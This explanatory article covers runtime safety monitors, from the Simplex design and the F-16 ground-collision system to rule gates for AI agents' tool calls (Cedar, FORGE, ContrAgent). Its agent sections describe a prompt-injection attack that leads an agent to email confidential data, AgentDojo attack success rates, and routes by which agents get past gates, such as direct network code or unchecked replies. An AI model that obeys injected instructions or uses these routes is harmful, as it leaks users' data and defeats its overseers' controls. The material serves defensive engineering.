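Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the *Simplex* design in the 1990s. A *primary controller*, which can be a neural network, a complicated program or a person, does the normal work. A *monitor* predicts whether a simple *backup controller* could still keep the system safe after the primary controller's next command. If not, the monitor switches control to the backup. One of Sha's examples was the Boeing 777, whose advanced flight-control software has a simpler backup based on the older 747.

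The backup doesn't need to do the primary controller's job. A delivery robot's backup might only stop the robot. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental to the design. A second copy of the primary controller would help much less because, as *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out, copies can share design faults, which are common in learned components.

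Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the monitor's test for a system that moves in steps. Let A be the set of acceptable states, for example those in which a car hasn't hit a wall. Let B be a smaller set inside A that the system never leaves while the backup is in control, such as standing still in front of the wall. Write x for the current state, u for the proposed command, F(x, u) for the state it leads to, and φ(i, z) for the state that the backup would reach i steps after state z. The monitor lets u through if, for z = F(x, u):

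φ(i, z) is in A for every i from 0 to N − 1, and φ(N, z) is in B

Otherwise it uses the backup's command. The condition covers one step under the primary controller followed by N steps under the backup.

The car whose brakes slow it by 8 m/s every second needs v²/16 metres to stop from v m/s. Suppose it is 14 m from a wall and moving at 14 m/s, and each command lasts 0.1 seconds. If the primary controller proposes coasting, the car will be 12.6 m from the wall after that command and need 12.25 m to stop, so the monitor allows it. If the controller proposes accelerating at 3 m/s², the car will be 12.59 m away and need 12.78 m, so the monitor rejects the command and the car brakes.

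A state is *recoverable* if the backup could start there, stay in A and be in B after N steps. The monitor lets a command through only if it leads to a recoverable state. When the monitor uses the backup instead, the system moves one step along an escape path that already ends in B. Since the backup never leaves B once there, the new state is also recoverable. A system that starts in a recoverable state therefore always stays in one, whatever commands the primary controller sends.

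| Part | What engineers have to establish |
|---|---|
| Primary controller | Nothing, for this guarantee |
| Backup controller | It never leaves B once it is there |
| Monitor and switch | They apply the test correctly and finish before the next command is due |
| Environment model | The predictions F and φ match the real vehicle closely enough |
| Starting state | It is recoverable |

Outside B, even the backup controller does not need a proof. Hobbs and colleagues describe systems in which an unverified program, such as a neural network, proposes escape paths. The monitor simulates each path, and if a new one fails the check, the vehicle follows the last path that passed.

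The monitor can simulate the escape during operation, as in this test, or check whether the current state lies in a region that engineers have calculated in advance. Calculating such a region can be intractable for complicated vehicles. Simulation is usually feasible, but longer predictions are less accurate, and a program that checks only a finite number of moments can miss a brief violation between them.

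#### What a single escape costs

A shield from a safety game blocks an action only if no later actions could guarantee safety. A Simplex monitor is stricter, because it blocks every action from which its own backup couldn't recover. If the backup can brake but not steer, the monitor will stop a car that could have steered around the obstacle.

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues reduce this drawback by giving a path-following robot several backup controllers. They calculate before deployment the states from which each controller can recover, and the monitor uses the results that fit the robot's current circumstances. The robot stayed safe when the researchers injected faults and when a learned model controlled it. Each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds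 at worst, less than a tenth of the time between commands.

Using several monitors can also lead to conflicting commands. Schneider's result that monitors in a row enforce all their rules together applies to monitors that only refuse actions, and an aircraft in flight can't just stop. One monitor may command a climb to avoid the ground while another commands a turn to stay out of forbidden airspace. Hobbs and colleagues describe a system that deals with the most critical danger first, as a pilot would, so the aircraft may enter the forbidden airspace. Engineers can instead design one monitor that looks for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but this costs more and takes longer.

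### Ground collision avoidance in the F-16

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force had installed on these jets less than two years earlier, then rolled the aircraft upright and put it into a climb.

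Auto GCAS is a Simplex system with a human as the primary controller. It continuously predicts the path the aircraft would take if the recovery manoeuvre began, and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If the path would come too close to the ground, the system takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity). It returns control once the aircraft will clear the terrain.

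The F-16 always uses the same manoeuvre. Engineers can verify a single manoeuvre in advance and predict its path quickly, although a custom path for each situation might save some altitude. Pilots also liked that the manoeuvre matched their training.

#### Intervening late enough

Fighter pilots often fly close to the ground on purpose, so a cautious system would keep interrupting them. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they felt uncomfortable. From their reactions, the developers concluded that an automatic recovery isn't a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, since an attentive pilot would already have acted. In a dive like the student's, at about 900 feet per second, the aircraft travels about 1,350 feet in that time.

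The developers listed preventing collisions third among their requirements, after "do no harm" and "do not interfere". The recovery must not start during landing or aerial refuelling, at very low speed, or when a component it depends on has failed. Pilots can interrupt it, choose a mode with smaller safety margins or turn the system off. *Auto GCAS*, a page by the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, also mentions the override.

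The gaps in this gate's coverage are therefore deliberate. A disoriented pilot who is sure that the aircraft is climbing could override the manoeuvre that would have saved him. But pilots might never have accepted a system without an off switch. Hobbs and colleagues report that the switch increased test pilots' trust. They also report one pilot's view that a single needless recovery would probably make pilots turn the system off.

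#### How many crashes it has prevented

Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, a 2016 Air Force magazine article, reported the first four saves. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which helped develop the system, has published two later counts, one in an article about a congressional commission's December 2020 final report and a higher one in its *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. Lockheed Martin's count is the highest. Its page is undated, but the head of the company's Israeli branch recently gave the same figures as a minimum, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

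| Source | Aircraft | Pilots | Date of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapiro | 4 | 4 | May 2016 |
| AFRL, earlier count | 10 | 11 | December 2020 or soon after |
| AFRL, later count | 11 | 12 | Undated |
| Lockheed Martin | 12 | 13 | Undated, repeated in December 2026 |

The totals probably differ because they are from different dates. In 2016 the Air Force expected the system to save 10 lives over the F-16's remaining service, and by these counts it has already saved more than that.

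A count of saves leaves out the times when the system should have acted and didn't, so it can't give a success rate. Pete Mapes, an Air Force physician whose research helped to get Auto GCAS installed, had rejected an earlier study of crashes because it "did not have denominators", and the same objection applies here. It can also be unclear what would have happened without the system. The instructor in Arizona couldn't tell at first whether the system or the student had pulled up, and according to Lockheed Martin, the student woke up during the manoeuvre and pulled harder. Shapiro writes that the student had been less than four seconds from death, so this was very likely a real save.

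AFRL also states that 75% of F-16 deaths come from flying a controllable aircraft into the ground, and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these. The 98% figure is better read as an estimate, because AFRL gives no record of crashes with and without the system to support it.

In at least one documented case, Auto GCAS was unavailable when a pilot needed it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* (2024) describes an F-16 that lost part of its electrical power 11 seconds after taking off in South Korea in May 2023. Auto GCAS depended on the same power supply as the navigation system and several displays, so all of them failed within half a minute. The pilot couldn't find the horizon in the clouds and ejected at 710 feet.

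Shapiro reports that flight tests up to 2010 included 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, but needless recoveries are harder to assess because neither AFRL nor Lockheed Martin publishes a count of them alongside its count of saves. Israel is about to fit the system to its F-16s, and Aviation Week reports that the US Navy will put it on two more types of aircraft.

### Checking the ACAS X tables

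Airliners carry a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) led the development of its successor, ACAS X, which looks up its advice in a table. A program computed the table in advance from a Markov decision process that balances the risk of a collision against the disruption of needless alerts. The table is explicit, but it is far too large to read, and good average performance doesn't guarantee that every entry is safe.

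In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin, André Platzer and colleagues derived formulas for exactly when such advice is safe, meaning that the two aircraft can't come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. They assumed that the other aircraft keeps its vertical speed and that the pilot follows the advice with at least a certain acceleration, possibly after a delay. They proved the formulas correct with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous movement.

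The formulas must cover more than the moment when the aircraft pass, as an invented encounter shows. Suppose two aircraft are flying level, one 100 feet above the other, and will pass in 15 seconds. The lower one is advised to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. Its pilot reacts after 5 seconds and accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity, about 8 feet per second squared. The aircraft takes 3.1 seconds to reach the required speed, climbing 39 feet, and gains another 172 feet in the remaining 6.9 seconds. It passes 111 feet above the other aircraft, which seems acceptable. But if they approach each other at 800 feet per second, they come within 500 feet horizontally 0.6 seconds before they pass, when the vertical gap is only 95 feet.

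Jeannin and colleagues compared their formulas with a development version of the real table across about 650 billion combinations of positions, speeds and advice, and found counterexamples in roughly 2%. This percentage doesn't measure the chance of an accident, because many of these situations may rarely occur. ACAS X also updates its advice every second, so a later instruction can often correct an earlier one. The researchers therefore derived further formulas for advice that may be unsafe on its own but still leaves time for a correction. This applies the Simplex condition, with the follow-up advice providing the recovery.

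The neural networks for ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, imitate tables of this kind, so a network could reproduce its table perfectly and still give bad advice if the table is wrong.

### A formula for following distance

In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, published Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS gives formulas for a few principles of careful driving, such as not hitting the car in front, not cutting in recklessly and being careful where visibility is poor. A self-driving car can plan its route with any learned model as long as a gate checks the result against these formulas.

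The best-known formula gives the minimum distance to the car in front:

d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2c)

Here v is the speed of the rear car and w is the speed of the front car. The rear car's response time is ρ, and a is its maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most c. If d is negative, any distance is enough.

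The first two terms are how far the rear car travels before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. For two cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with a response time of 1 second, a = 2 m/s², b = 5 m/s² and c = 8 m/s², the result is 25 + 1 + 72.9 − 39.1, or about 60 m. The common advice to stay two seconds behind gives 50 m.

If the gap becomes too small, the car has to brake by at least b after the response time, until the distance is safe again. This required response is the backup controller, and d marks the edge of the region from which it can recover. As before, the proof that the rear car won't hit the front car relies on one escape always remaining available.

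The safe distance depends heavily on the assumptions. If the rear car must brake at 8 m/s² instead of 5 whenever it gets too close, the distance falls from 60 m to about 33 m, but the hard braking is unpleasant for its passengers and for people in the car behind. On a busy motorway, other drivers will keep moving into a 60 m gap. In 2022 the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard that lists which assumptions about other road users such formulas need but leaves the values to developers and regulators.

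Under the theorem, a car that follows the rules shouldn't *cause* a collision, but another driver can still run into it. If every car followed the rules and the assumptions held, there would be no collisions. A formula that needs a cyclist's position gives no protection if the car doesn't detect the cyclist.

### Translating road law into temporal logic

A car that never causes a crash can still drive illegally, so researchers have also translated traffic law into formulas. Albert Rizaldi and colleagues formalised German overtaking rules in 2017, and in 2020 Sebastian Maierhofer and colleagues did the same for German motorways. They used metric temporal logic, which adds time limits to operators such as "always" and "eventually". Simplified, the rule on following distance becomes:

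always (if *a car is directly ahead* and not *it cut in within the last 3 seconds*, then *the distance is safe*)

Without the exception, a driver would break the rule whenever someone else moved into the gap. The law doesn't give a number of seconds for this, so whoever writes the formula has to choose one. It also requires a sufficient distance only "as a rule", without listing the exceptions.

Other provisions are even less precise. German law forbids drivers from braking hard without a compelling reason, or from driving so slowly without good reason that they hold up traffic. A program can easily test for hard braking once someone has set a threshold. But an animal on the road may or may not be a compelling reason, depending on its size and how close the next car is, and no list of reasons will be complete. A basic clause also requires constant caution and mutual consideration, which seem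 hard to express as a predicate.

Courts sometimes supply numbers that traffic law leaves out. The law allows drivers to overtake only when they are travelling substantially faster than the other vehicle. In 2008 a court in Hamm ruled that a lorry on a motorway should finish overtaking within about 45 seconds, which corresponds to a speed difference of roughly 10 km/h. This limit is easy to write as a formula, but it came from a dispute about lorries and may not fit a car on a country road.

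An overtaking driver must also return to the right "as soon as possible". If this were formalized to require only that the car eventually returns, it would be a liveness property, which no gate could enforce by refusing actions. Adding a deadline makes the rule enforceable, but the gate will then sometimes force the car into a gap that a careful driver would have avoided.

Traffic rules can also conflict. If a broken-down van blocks the lane next to a solid line, a car can't legally go round it, although most drivers would wait for a clear road and cross the line. In 2019, Andrea Censi and colleagues proposed *rulebooks*, which rank the rules so that a car breaks a less important one, such as staying inside the line, rather than risk hitting somebody. Choosing the ranking is a moral and legal decision, and no proof can show that it is right.

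### Getting an autonomous aircraft approved

In commercial aircraft, a catastrophic failure must be extremely improbable, which means about one in a billion flight hours. Nobody can show this for a large neural network by testing. Hobbs and colleagues therefore describe run-time assurance, their general term for Simplex and similar designs, as a near-term path to certification. Engineers verify the monitor and the backup, and don't have to repeat this work when they retrain the network.

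If the primary controller gets into trouble once in 1,000 hours, and the gate fails once in a million such cases, disaster follows about once in a billion hours. But testing alone can't establish a figure like one in a million, which is why proofs about the gate matter. Even 1,670 recoveries without a failure, as in the Auto GCAS tests, only support a failure rate below about 1 in 560 with 95% confidence, and only if real emergencies resemble the tests. The calculation also assumes that the gate and the primary controller fail independently, which wasn't true of the F-16 in South Korea.

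The standards organisation ASTM International published F3269, the first standard for run-time assurance in unmanned aircraft, in 2017 and revised it in 2021. It describes an architecture in which a monitor can switch from a complex function to one of several recovery functions. The revision also allows designs that adjust a command gradually instead of switching. An aircraft that follows a standard like this still needs approval from a regulator, who has to accept compliance as evidence for that particular aircraft.

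Regulators have been open to run-time monitors with backup controllers but want other safeguards too. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning lists monitoring a learned model's output and switching to a conventional backup as ways to reduce the remaining risk. The agency still expects evidence about the model's training data, training and testing. The FAA's 2024 roadmap proposes starting with lower-risk uses, relying on industry standards where possible, and treating systems that keep learning in service separately from those that stay fixed. Hobbs and colleagues write that run-time assurance should add to confidence in the primary controller and can't replace it. If the primary controller is bad enough, the aircraft will spend much of its time in recovery manoeuvres.

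## Authorisation rules for the tool calls of AI agents

An aircraft's gate needs a backup controller because the aircraft can't stop in mid-air. A customer-service agent's gate can mostly just refuse tool calls, since a refund it blocks today can usually still go out tomorrow. Companies have long used authorisation rules for such refusals, for example to determine who may open which file.

The tool call is a natural place to apply such rules. A language model only produces text, so to issue a refund it writes the name of a tool and some inputs, such as an order number and an amount, and an ordinary program then calls the payment service. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, argues in *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* that controls belong at this point because the model can't affect the outside world directly. The call is also easy to test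 because it already contains the refund amount, whereas a gate for a car may need a neural network to find the obstacle in a camera image.

A company could instead have a person approve every call, but AWS warns that people tire of this, and long tasks make it impractical. In December 2026 AWS launched Greenlight, a service that uses automated reasoning to block tool calls that break a company's rules (Pogorelec, 2026, *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*). At the launch, chief executive Matt Garman said that an agent with an error rate of 0.1% per step has only about a 35% chance of getting through 1,000 steps correctly (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*). If the errors are independent, the chance is closer to 37%. A gate prevents only some of these errors. For example, it stops a refund above the limit, but not a permitted refund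 to the wrong customer.

### Permit and forbid rules

AWS's open-source language Cedar is a good example of how such rules work, because its designers chose its features so that a computer could analyse the rules. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, describe the design. Every request names a *principal* (who is asking), an *action* and a *resource* (what the action applies to), and comes with a *context* that holds other data, such as the inputs of a tool call. Here is a simplified rule for refunds:

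```
permit (principal, action == Action::"ProcessRefund", resource)
when { principal.tier == "Gold" && context.input.refundAmount < 100 };
```

This *permit* rule allows refunds of less than $100 for customers in the "Gold" tier. A *forbid* rule has the same form. Cedar allows a request if at least one *permit* rule applies and no *forbid* rule does. If no rule applies, Cedar denies the request, so an agent can't use a new tool until somebody writes a *permit* rule that covers it.

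The order of Cedar rules doesn't matter, unlike in many firewalls, where the first matching line decides. Evaluating a rule changes no data, and the decision depends only on which rules apply. A new forbid rule can therefore only reduce what the agent may do, and a new permit rule can only extend it. A security team can add a ban without reading everyone else's rules first, but making an exception to a ban requires editing the ban itself, because a permit rule can't override it.

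Cedar applies only rules that evaluate to true, so a ban has no effect if evaluating it produces an error. Suppose a rule forbids refunds when an order's "disputed" field is true, but some orders have no such field. Evaluating the rule for one of these orders produces an error, and a permit rule may then let the refund through. Cedar's *validator* catches this problem before deployment. It compares the rules with a *schema*, a list of the actions and data fields that can occur, and rejects any rule that reads an optional field without first checking that it exists. Validation is optional, so a company has to make sure it happens.

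### Turning rules into formulas

The validator can't detect conflicts between rules. AWS gives the example of two refund rules that each look reasonable on their own. One permits refunds under $100 for Gold customers, and the other forbids refunds under $500 for Gold and Platinum customers.

To check them, a program translates both rules into formulas. It treats the customer's tier *t* and the amount *x* as unknowns and asks an SMT solver for values that satisfy the permit rule but not the forbid rule:

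t = Gold and x < 100 and not ((t = Gold or t = Platinum) and x < 500)

The first part makes the customer Gold. The last part then requires x to be at least 500, but x also has to be below 100. The formula has no solution, so the forbid rule cancels the permit rule for every refund. Perhaps the author meant to forbid refunds of $500 *or more*. With that change the solver finds a solution, such as a $99 refund for a Gold customer. The analysis shows that one of the rules has no effect, but not which rule is wrong.

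This mistake is fairly harmless, because the agent refuses too much and customers will complain. A mistake in the other direction is more dangerous. In another of AWS's examples, a rule permits bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 items, unless the order includes limited-edition products. Someone changes the exception to "unless the order includes limited-edition products and has more than 200 items". The rule now has an extra condition and looks stricter. To compare the versions, the program asks for an order that the new rule allows and the old one doesn't:

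q ≥ 50 and not (L and q > 200) and not (q ≥ 50 and not L)

Here q is the number of items, and L means that the order includes limited-edition products. The formula is true for limited-edition orders of 50 to 200 items, and AWS gives a 73-item order as an example. The reverse search, for an order that only the old rule allows, finds none. The new rule is therefore strictly more permissive. If neither search had found an order, the two rules would be equivalent. If both had found one, each rule would allow orders that the other blocks.

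#### Sound, complete and decidable

Cutler and colleagues designed this translation to have three properties:

- It is *sound*: if the analysis reports that two rule sets are equivalent, no request exists on which they differ.
- It is *complete*: if the analysis reports a difference, it is a real one and not a false alarm.
- It is *decidable*: the solver can always reach an answer, though this doesn't limit how long it may take.

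"Real" here means possible under the schema. A refund of −$5 is under $100, so the solver may use it as an example unless something excludes negative amounts. The rule allows such a request, even though the company may consider it absurd.

Getting all three properties together was difficult because Cedar can arrange users and teams in a hierarchy. The condition "team A is inside team B, and team B is inside team A" can never be true, but a solver with no information about hierarchies will produce an example with two such teams and raise a false alarm. To prevent this, the program adds the statement that a team is never inside itself, but only for the teams and users that the rules refer to. Adding it for all teams would make the problem undecidable, and the solver may then time out. The restricted version is enough because a Cedar rule has no general loops and can access only a fixed number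 of teams and users.

NVIDIA is also adopting Cedar for OpenShell, which runs agents in a sandbox (a closed-off environment with limited access to files and the network). *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) gives as one reason that comparing Cedar rule sets is decidable, so it can be done reliably.

### Speed and proofs

Cutler and colleagues tested the analysis on rules for three example applications: a file-sharing service, a code-hosting service and a to-do list. They replaced each rule that covered several actions with one rule per action, and used the program to check that the new rules were equivalent to the old ones. Translating and solving took 75.1 milliseconds on average. They then added an action, classed as a kind of "write", that the old rule covered but the new ones didn't. The program found the difference in 55 to 134 milliseconds. Someone writing rules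 could run such a check after every edit, though it might take longer with a company's thousands of rules.

They also compared how fast Cedar decides single requests with two other languages. OpenFGA bases permissions on relationships such as "owner of", and Rego is based on Datalog. These are median times for the file-sharing service, in microseconds:

| Language | 5 users, groups, documents and folders of each kind | 50 of each kind |
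|---|---|---|
| Cedar | 4 | 5 |
| OpenFGA | 89 | 219 |
| Rego | 76 | 676 |

Across the three applications, Cedar was 28.7 to 35.2 times faster than OpenFGA and 42.8 to 80.8 times faster than Rego. Most of the researchers worked at Amazon. They acknowledge that OpenFGA's in-memory storage isn't built for speed and that Rego would do much better if the application worked out all group memberships in advance. The difference hardly matters for AI agents, because even 676 microseconds is tiny next to the seconds a language model often needs to choose its next action.

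The researchers also wrote a version of Cedar in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. They proved that a forbid rule always overrides a permit rule, that Cedar denies a request unless some permit rule applies, and that the validator catches the errors it is meant to catch. Writing the proofs exposed several bugs. The proofs don't cover the version that companies run, which is written in Rust, a faster language. To check that version, the researchers run both on many random requests and compare the results. Random testing has uncovered nearly two dozen bugs.

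In 2024 the proof that the translation into formulas is sound and complete existed only on paper. AWS reports in *Introducing Cedar Analysis* that it has since completed the proof in Lean. The proof does not cover the solver, a separate program that works on the resulting formulas.

### No loops and no memory

Cedar is this easy to analyse because it leaves out many language features. A rule can test whether an order contains a limited-edition product, but it can't loop through the items and compare each price with a limit. The application has to find the highest price and pass it to the rule.

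Standard Cedar also has no memory of earlier requests, as AWS notes in *Temporal policies*. A policy author can still write "permit a refund if the order is approved", but the application has to supply the approval as a fact. In the session "approve, refund, refund", the application must also withdraw the approval after the first refund, or Cedar will allow the second. The solver treats "approved" as an unknown that may be true or false, so the analysis can't reveal that the application failed to withdraw the approval.

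The three-state machine that handles approvals is then part of the application's ordinary code, where it may not have been verified. Writing such a rule in the gate itself requires a language with temporal operators, such as Dogwood, which AWS now offers.

### Cedar in Amazon's agent service

In December 2025, AWS introduced a preview of Cedar rules for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents. It released the rules to all customers on 3 March 2026, according to *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

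The documentation, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, describes a gateway between the agent and its tools. The gateway checks each request against the rules, which can refer to the user's identity and the inputs of the call, and logs every decision. AWS's article on its choice of Cedar adds that once a company attaches rules to the gateway, it blocks everything by default. Before accepting new rules, the service analyses them together and rejects them all if it finds a problem such as the cancelled refund rule. When the agent requests its list of tools, the gateway leaves out those that the rules would always deny.

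Other statements are closer to advertising. The announcement *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more* (2025) promises that the rules keep agents within limits "without slowing down". This is plausible for the decision itself, which takes Cedar microseconds, but a gateway can also add a network connection. AWS also calls the gateway a checkpoint that the model can't circumvent. That is true only if the agent has no other way to reach the tools, and the same article says that the rules are enforced only on traffic that goes through the gateway.

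A rule can easily depend on a fact that the model can get wrong, as one of AWS's own examples shows. AWS explains that the model supplies the inputs of a call but can't alter the login token that gives the customer's tier. Yet its sample rule against refunds more than 90 days after the order takes the order date from those inputs. If the model supplies last week's date for an order from two years ago, the rule won't stop the refund. To prevent this, the date would have to come from the company's order database.

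### Tracing where data came from

Some requirements depend on how the agent got its information. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a document from a supplier, and the document contains a hidden instruction to send internal data to an attacker, an attack called *prompt injection*. The agent reads the document, opens a confidential file, and then calls the email tool with an outside address. Agents often send legitimate emails to outside addresses, so a rule that checks only the last call can't identify the attack.

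FORGE, the Datalog gate that Palumbo and colleagues built, records every message, tool call and tool result in a graph, with links showing which events each one may depend on. Its rules for this case are, in words:

1. An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event.
2. An event carries a secret if it is sensitive input or depends on an event that carries a secret.
3. Deny an action if it sends something outside the company, is tainted and carries a secret.

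The email depends on the supplier's document, which is untrusted input, so the email is tainted. It also depends on the confidential file, so it carries a secret. All three conditions in the last rule are true, so FORGE blocks the email. If the email had not depended on the confidential file, FORGE would have allowed it.

The first two rules refer to themselves, so they also work if the agent passes its notes to a second agent, which passes them to a third. Cedar can follow its built-in hierarchy of teams to any depth, but policy writers can't define new relations that refer to themselves. A Cedar rule could block emails labelled "tainted" and "secret", but the application would have to track the labels in its own code.

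Datalog makes the tracking part of the rules, but this limits how well the rules can be analysed. Cedar's tools can always determine whether a new version of the rules allows anything the old one didn't. The tracking rules in Datalog are recursive, so an author who edits them can't rely on getting that answer. FORGE's rules can also call outside code, such as a classifier, which an analysis of the rules alone wouldn't cover.

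Nobody can tell which part of a conversation led a language model to write a particular sentence, so as a precaution FORGE's graph links each new message to everything that was in the model's context. Some of these links may be unnecessary and cause the gate to block a harmless action, but a missing link could let an attack through. Palumbo and colleagues warn that links can be missing when one step starts several tasks at once and those tasks send their own messages.

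#### What FORGE prevented and what it cost

Palumbo and colleagues first tried the email attack on a small model, GPT-4.1-mini. With only an instruction not to leak data, the agent sent the secret to the attacker in all five trials. With FORGE, it never sent the secret and still completed the harmless version of the task every time.

They ran a much larger test on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides an attacker's instructions in the results of tool calls. The agent used GPT-4o, an older model. All the runs below also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, a simple defence that comes with the benchmark. An attack counts as successful only if FORGE didn't block it:

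| Added defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| A language model selects the allowed tools in advance | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE, with strict rules | 0.3% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| FORGE, with detailed rules | 0.2% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

The strict rules block every consequential action once the agent has seen untrusted content. Almost any web page or incoming email is untrusted, so the agent could finish only a third of its tasks. The detailed rules check whether the user asked for the specific effect and where the target, such as an account number, came from. They nearly doubled the number of completed tasks without letting more attacks through.

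Even so, the share of ordinary tasks completed was 21 percentage points lower with the detailed rules than with no added defence, and 11 points lower than with the preselected tools. That loss may be worthwhile for a bank but not for an agent that only looks up train times. The premise that the agent can still do enough useful work is therefore hardest to meet when it has to work with text from strangers.

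In customer service, the FORGE gate made agents more successful on average. Palumbo and colleagues translated the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench into Datalog and tested three stronger models, which also had the policies in their instructions. The average success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the retail tasks. When FORGE blocks a call, it gives the agent the reason, and the agent can often correct its mistake. On the airline tasks, the weakest model, GPT-5.2, gained most, from 63% to 77.5%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell slightly, from 82.5% to 81%.

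Another test used a group of agents that look up side effects in a US government database of drug labels. An agent needs a supervisor's approval before querying the database, and the approval is valid only for that agent's current session. In 15 runs, the agents made 40 unauthorised queries without FORGE and none with it. All 15 answers were still correct with FORGE, but the runs took 67 seconds on average instead of 59, mainly because blocked agents had to get approval and try again. FORGE's own decisions took a median of 0.19 milliseconds in the airline test.

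### What doesn't pass through the gate

Palumbo and colleagues' guarantee that FORGE enforces its rules holds only if the facts it receives are accurate and every relevant action reaches it before taking effect. Security engineers call the second condition *complete mediation*, and agents can break it in several ways.

The attacks that still succeeded against FORGE in AgentDojo used the agent's final reply to the user, which FORGE didn't check. A reply can do harm without any tool call. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot had misinformed him about refunds. A limit on the refund tool wouldn't have prevented that. A company can send replies through the gate too, but the gate then has to check free text, which has no "amount" field to compare with a limit.

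An agent may also have another way to reach the same service, since many agents can write and run code that can contact a payment service directly. FORGE partly covers this by intercepting calls in several common agent frameworks and in two widely used Python libraries for web requests. Code that opens a network connection at a lower level still gets past it.

Keeping the login details out of the agent's reach is more reliable. FORGE can add them to a web request after approving it, so the agent never needs to hold them. If the payment service accepts only requests with those details, an agent that bypasses the gate can't issue a refund. A sandbox that blocks all other network traffic gives further protection.

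Leaks through shared memory are easier to overlook than leaks through messages. OpenClaw, a personal agent, can hold separate conversations with several people but keep one memory for all of them. What one person tells it about their health can then reach another person's conversation without anyone sending a message. Palumbo and colleagues had to write rules specifically for this.

Finally, a single tool call can contain many actions. AWS describes an agent that has permission to use a tool and queries it about a group of patients. The gateway logs the call, and the tool then queries a clinical database. A rule about who may use the tool doesn't determine which patients' records the tool reads. Scripts have the same problem, because a gate that checks only the command "run this script" can't distinguish a script that reads one log file from one that deletes a directory. AWS's *Introducing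 Trusted Remote Execution* presents a system in which scripts have no direct access to the computer. They must request each operation, such as reading a file, and the system checks each request against Cedar rules.

*Tether* (2026) works at a lower level, monitoring the agent's processes, files and network connections in a sandbox. A gate at this level is harder to bypass, but the activity it monitors is harder to interpret. A refund that appears as "ProcessRefund, $90" in a tool call may appear here only as an encrypted message to a payment server. A company that wants to limit refunds to $100 therefore still needs a gate at the tool call, and can use the lower one to make sure that the agent can't access the money another way.

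## Rules about the order of an agent's actions

Many company procedures are mostly about the order of steps. A customer-service agent has to identify the customer before it opens their order and get consent before it cancels anything. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test case in which a customer wanted to return a camera and gave an order number. The agent looked up the order and told the customer what was in it without first identifying them. A second language model, DynaGuard, checked each action against the written policy but didn't stop the agent.

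The lookup was a perfectly ordinary call that came too early, so a gate needs a record of earlier calls to catch it.

### From a formula to a refusal

Xiao and colleagues' gate, ContrAgent, uses temporal logic for rules about the order of an agent's actions. Its predicates are tests that a program can run without a language model, such as whether a call's argument matches a pattern.

In one of their examples, an approval has to come before any refund, and no refund may exceed $42:

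(not *refund* until *approve*) and always (if *refund*, then *amount at most $42*)

The matching state machine reads the results of the three tests at each step:

| Current state | after an approval | after a refund of up to $42 | after a larger refund | after anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval yet (start) | approved | violation | violation | no approval yet |
| Approved | approved | approved | violation | approved |
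| Violation | violation | violation | violation | violation |

Suppose the agent has an approval and proposes a refund of $50. The predicates evaluate the refund as above $42, so the next state would be "violation". The gate therefore refuses the call and returns the reason to the agent. It also removes the call from the trace and resets any counter the call would have raised.

An author can also have the gate substitute a safer call or ask a person. If the gate allows a call, it also checks the tool's result before the agent sees it. It can withhold a bad result, but it can't undo what the tool has already done.

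The formula uses the strict "until", so a session in which the customer only asks about opening hours would count as a failure when it ends.

### Looking for conflicts in advance

Each ContrAgent rule has two parts, an assumption about the environment and a guarantee that the agent must meet while the assumption holds. For example, the assumption may be that the company's policy service supplies valid refund limits, and the guarantee that the agent stays within them. If the service fails, anyone reading the log can see that the environment was at fault, not the agent.

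Before deployment, a program checks whether any session could satisfy all the assumptions and guarantees together. If none could, it lists the smallest groups of rules that can't all hold. For example, a rule that every session must end with an email conflicts with a rule that bans emails. The program doesn't report a conflict between rules that never apply together, such as one for customers with an account and one for customers without.

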